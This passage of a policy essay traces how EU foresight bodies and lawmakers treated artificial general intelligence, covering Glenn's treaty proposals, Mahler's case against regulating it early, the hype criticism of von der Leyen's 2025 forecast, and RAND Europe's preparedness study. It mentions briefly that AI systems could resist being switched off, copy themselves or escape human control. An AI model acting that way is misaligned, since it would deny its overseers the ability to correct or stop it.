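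Glenn also connected AI to catastrophic misuse, which the well-known EU foresight papers before 2023 had not done. He cited a drug-design program that had proposed 40,000 toxic molecules in under six hours, and he expected criminals with AGI to pose an even greater threat. He wrote that the molecules were for "bioweapons", although the experiment was about chemical weapons. He recommended that the Commission work with a United Nations centre on crime and AI, and so proposed a policy response to catastrophic misuse as well as to loss of control.

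Glenn's nine recommendations included drafting an EU text for a global AGI treaty, funding research on initial conditions and on auditing, and starting talks with Interpol about enforcement. He admitted that effective governance "seems impossible" today but thought governments had to try.

The paper's evidence is uneven. Glenn assumes that Vladimir Putin's 2017 remark about AI and world power must have referred to AGI because narrow AI already existed, but Putin could just as easily have meant better narrow AI. The annex prints ChatGPT's answers about international cooperation, which show what the program could write but add no expertise. These weaknesses would have given an official who disliked the subject easy reasons to ignore the paper.

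### Should officials have left AGI out?

In *Regulating Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* (2022), Tobias Mahler considered whether EU policy on AI was relevant to AGI. Mahler noted that researchers were unsure whether anyone could build it, called the worst scenarios of superintelligence highly controversial, and concluded that regulating existing narrow AI should come first. This makes sense for a lawyer, because a law has to define what it covers, and in 2022 nobody could inspect an AGI or test whether its developer had complied.

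Foresight has a lower threshold than regulation, because describing a possibility takes far less effort than regulating it. AI HLEG had given the usual reason for considering such possibilities, which is that a small chance of very great harm deserves attention. That reason is not enough by itself, because it would justify funding work on any catastrophe someone could imagine. There also has to be some evidence that the danger is real. For AGI there was some, because the AI researchers surveyed in 2016 saw some chance that it would arrive within a decade.

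Mahler also cites the sociologist David Collingridge, who described a dilemma about new technology. Society can easily change a technology early on, but doesn't yet know what it will do. By the time the effects are clear, people depend on it and change is difficult. Officials can use this as a reason to wait for better information or to start early. Foresight partly resolves the dilemma, because officials can decide in advance which developments would make them act.

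The argument from nearer harms is that time and money spent on superintelligence are not spent on problems such as biased hiring programs, which may already be denying people jobs. Some measures, such as independent testing and accident reporting, help with both problems. But the overlap is partial, because a test for bias in hiring doesn't show whether a system would resist being switched off. The better reply is that different officials can work on different problems. A labour inspectorate should concentrate on the hiring program, but the Commission also pays people to look 10 or 20 years ahead, and nearer harms are not a good reason for them to stop.

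Critics also say that talk of AGI distracts governments and serves the companies that engage in it. Shrishak and Birhane (2025), in *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course*, accuse the Commission of relying on the views of American technology executives in the middle of an AI bubble, which they call "policymaking by speculation". Executives gain from such talk because investors pay more for a company that may soon build AGI.

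Companies with an interest in AGI can still be right about it. If officials distrust what these companies tell them, they need their own assessment, and leaving AGI out of public foresight makes them more dependent on the companies. An independent assessment is hard to get because the people who know most about AGI often work for its developers, as the Commission's use of GoodAI shows.

Timing was a strong argument for planning for AGI. Glenn thought an international treaty might take ten, twenty or more years to agree and implement, while some experts expected AGI within ten to twenty years. Governments would therefore have to start work on a treaty before they were sure they needed one. To people who feared that early rules would stifle development, he replied that the rules would not block anything for at least ten years, because they would take that long to come into effect.

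This reply undermines Glenn's own plan, because he insisted that governance must come before AGI. If AGI might arrive within ten years and the rules take longer, they will also be too late to make it safe. The reply doesn't apply to EU law either. The EU adopted its AI Act three years after the Commission proposed it, soon enough to help or hinder companies still developing their systems.

### From intended uses to general-purpose models

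The Commission's April 2021 proposal for an AI Act sorted AI systems mainly by their intended use. It would have banned a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities, and set strict requirements for others, such as choosing job applicants. Mahler observed that it directly regulated only specific types of narrow AI. A general-purpose system fitted badly into this scheme because the same model might write a poem, sort job applications and explain how to attack a computer network.

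Governments noticed the gap before ChatGPT made it obvious. Glenn takes his definition of general-purpose AI from a 2021 Council document. In December 2022, participants at a conference at the European Parliament discussed these systems, but not AGI. After ChatGPT's success, the Parliament and the Council agreed on rules for the underlying models, and the final Act of 2024 has a separate chapter on them.

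Developers of models with "systemic risk" must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must assess and reduce the risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act never uses the term AGI, but its introductory text lists dangers that earlier EU foresight had hardly discussed, including help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, models that copy themselves, and loss of control over models that do not follow human intentions. The EU had therefore put catastrophic misuse and loss of control into law by 2024, but more than a year later ESPAS still left biological and chemical weapons out of its paper on AI and security.

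It may have helped that lawmakers didn't need to define AGI. They could regulate a model that might help someone make a pathogen without agreeing on whether it was generally intelligent. But the Act covers one model at a time, and testing a model cannot prevent the mass unemployment or military crisis that AGI might also cause.

A Code of Practice published in 2025 explains how developers can meet their obligations. *Open Letter*, published by ALLAI, reports that ALLAI's president, Catelijne Muller, signed an appeal to von der Leyen to resist last-minute attacks on the code. Muller, a former member of AI HLEG, rejected the claim that regulation stifles innovation. CERNAI, a research centre at the University of Pavia, reports that another letter urged the Commission to use all its enforcement powers over models with systemic risk. Its signatories included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and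 Stuart Russell and several members of the Parliament. By this stage the dispute had moved from whether to consider such risks to how firmly to enforce the rules.

### "Around 2050"

The Commission's expectations had also changed. In April 2025 its AI Continent Action Plan anticipated that the next generation of models might bring a leap "towards Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) capable of tackling highly complex and diverse tasks". The plan was mainly about computing power, data, skills and wider use of AI, and it used AGI as a reason for Europe to build more, much as the race with the United States and China had been used in 2018.

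Von der Leyen went further at the EU's annual budget conference on 20 May 2025. When the current budget was negotiated, she said, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050". She added, "Now we expect this to happen already next year."

Some reports overstated the remark. In the Italian translation in L'Indipendente's *La Commissione europea si allinea ufficialmente alla voce delle Big Tech* (2025), the Commission estimates that AI would "reach" human reasoning "only in 2050". MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025) also describes AI as reaching human-level reasoning by the following year. Von der Leyen used the vaguer word "approach", and reasoning is only one part of what AGI would need, since a machine might reason well about a legal case but be unable to run an office for a month.

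The MLex headline refers to an open letter that the Irish Council for Civil Liberties published on 10 November 2025. A week later, Shrishak and Birhane wrote that it had more than 200 signatories. After a long process to obtain the information, the scientists had learned that von der Leyen had relied on statements by the chief executives Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Sam Altman of OpenAI. The signatories called these "marketing statements driven by profit-motive and ideology" in the letter's opening, which the Czech blog *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (2025) reprints.

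They also accused the Commission of feeding a speculative bubble and weakening its own ability to regulate AI companies, according to The National (2025). CADE's *Scientists urge European Commission to retract “unscientific” AI claims* describes a similar concern, that executives' unverified assertions could distort EU policy. RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment* reports that the letter asked von der Leyen to retract the statement, examine companies' marketing claims carefully and seek impartial scientific evidence.

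The criticism of the Commission president's sources was justified, because she took a forecast from three people who sell AI or the chips it runs on, although the Commission's own science service had been assessing AI for years. Even so, the forecast has proved more accurate than its sources gave reason to expect. By late 2026, AI systems had proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, so "approach human reasoning" was too cautious, at least in mathematics. The scientists were right to ask for better evidence, but they would have been wrong to conclude that the statement was false.

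None of the ESPAS, EPSC or JRC documents described above gives 2050 as the date for human-level AI. The closest match from 2018 to 2020, when the 2021–2027 budget was being negotiated, is the JRC's forecast of "several decades". The surveys of AI researchers pointed to about 2060, but for a more demanding achievement. Von der Leyen's date of 2050 may have been a rough summary of such estimates, or of what officials told one another. Either way, it isn't evidence that EU foresight had studied the question and reached a date.

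### How well is Europe watching?

In December 2025, the research institute RAND Europe and the Centre for Future Generations published *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*, by Negele, Juijn and colleagues. The paper concluded that Europe wasn't ready for AGI, and that AGI was plausible between 2030 and 2040, or earlier. Progress during 2026 makes the early end of that range look more likely.

Negele and colleagues judged Europe's preparedness by what its governments know about the most advanced AI, how strong its position in the industry is, and how well its policies fit together. They estimated that Europe had about 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power and that its best models were 6 to 12 months behind the leaders. Governments' knowledge is the most relevant of the three to foresight, and they compared several countries and institutions.

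| Institution or country | Resources | Works on national security? |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | £100 million at first, with flexible pay and hiring | Yes |
| EU AI Office | €46 million at first, with stricter pay and hiring rules | No, because this is left to member states |
| INESIA (France) | A group of existing institutes, with less stable funding according to critics | Yes |
| Germany | No equivalent institute; AI experts work in separate ministries and agencies | In separate units |

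Unlike the British institute, the EU AI Office has the legal power to demand information from AI companies. But its team is too small to keep all the EU institutions informed about AI's progress, and limits on pay make it hard to recruit technical experts. Negele and colleagues think this staffing problem is easier to fix than Europe's shortage of chips, because the experts exist and governments mainly need to decide to hire them.

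The comparison leaves out the JRC, which had charted the generality of AI systems since 2020 and now does technical work for the AI Act. Including it would make the EU look somewhat better staffed. But the JRC set AGI aside despite having the expertise, so more staff will help only if someone asks them to study AGI.

Negele and colleagues recommend that the Commission president request an "AGI Preparedness Report" within about six months. It would cover how Europe can benefit from AGI without losing its independence, how its institutions can cope with rapid change, and how it can support international stability. A politically prominent lead author with technical credibility would work with a small team of experts and present the results to national leaders. Unlike the Commission's annual foresight reports, the report would concentrate on one development and specify who should do what, and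 when.

Their model is Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness, which changed the debate in Brussels but has so far changed little policy. A year later, the EU had fully implemented only 43 of the report's 383 recommendations. Negele and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that spending hundreds of billions of euros on the wrong data centres would be worse than waiting six months for advice. They reissued the paper in May 2026 with the same content, so it records no reply from the Commission.
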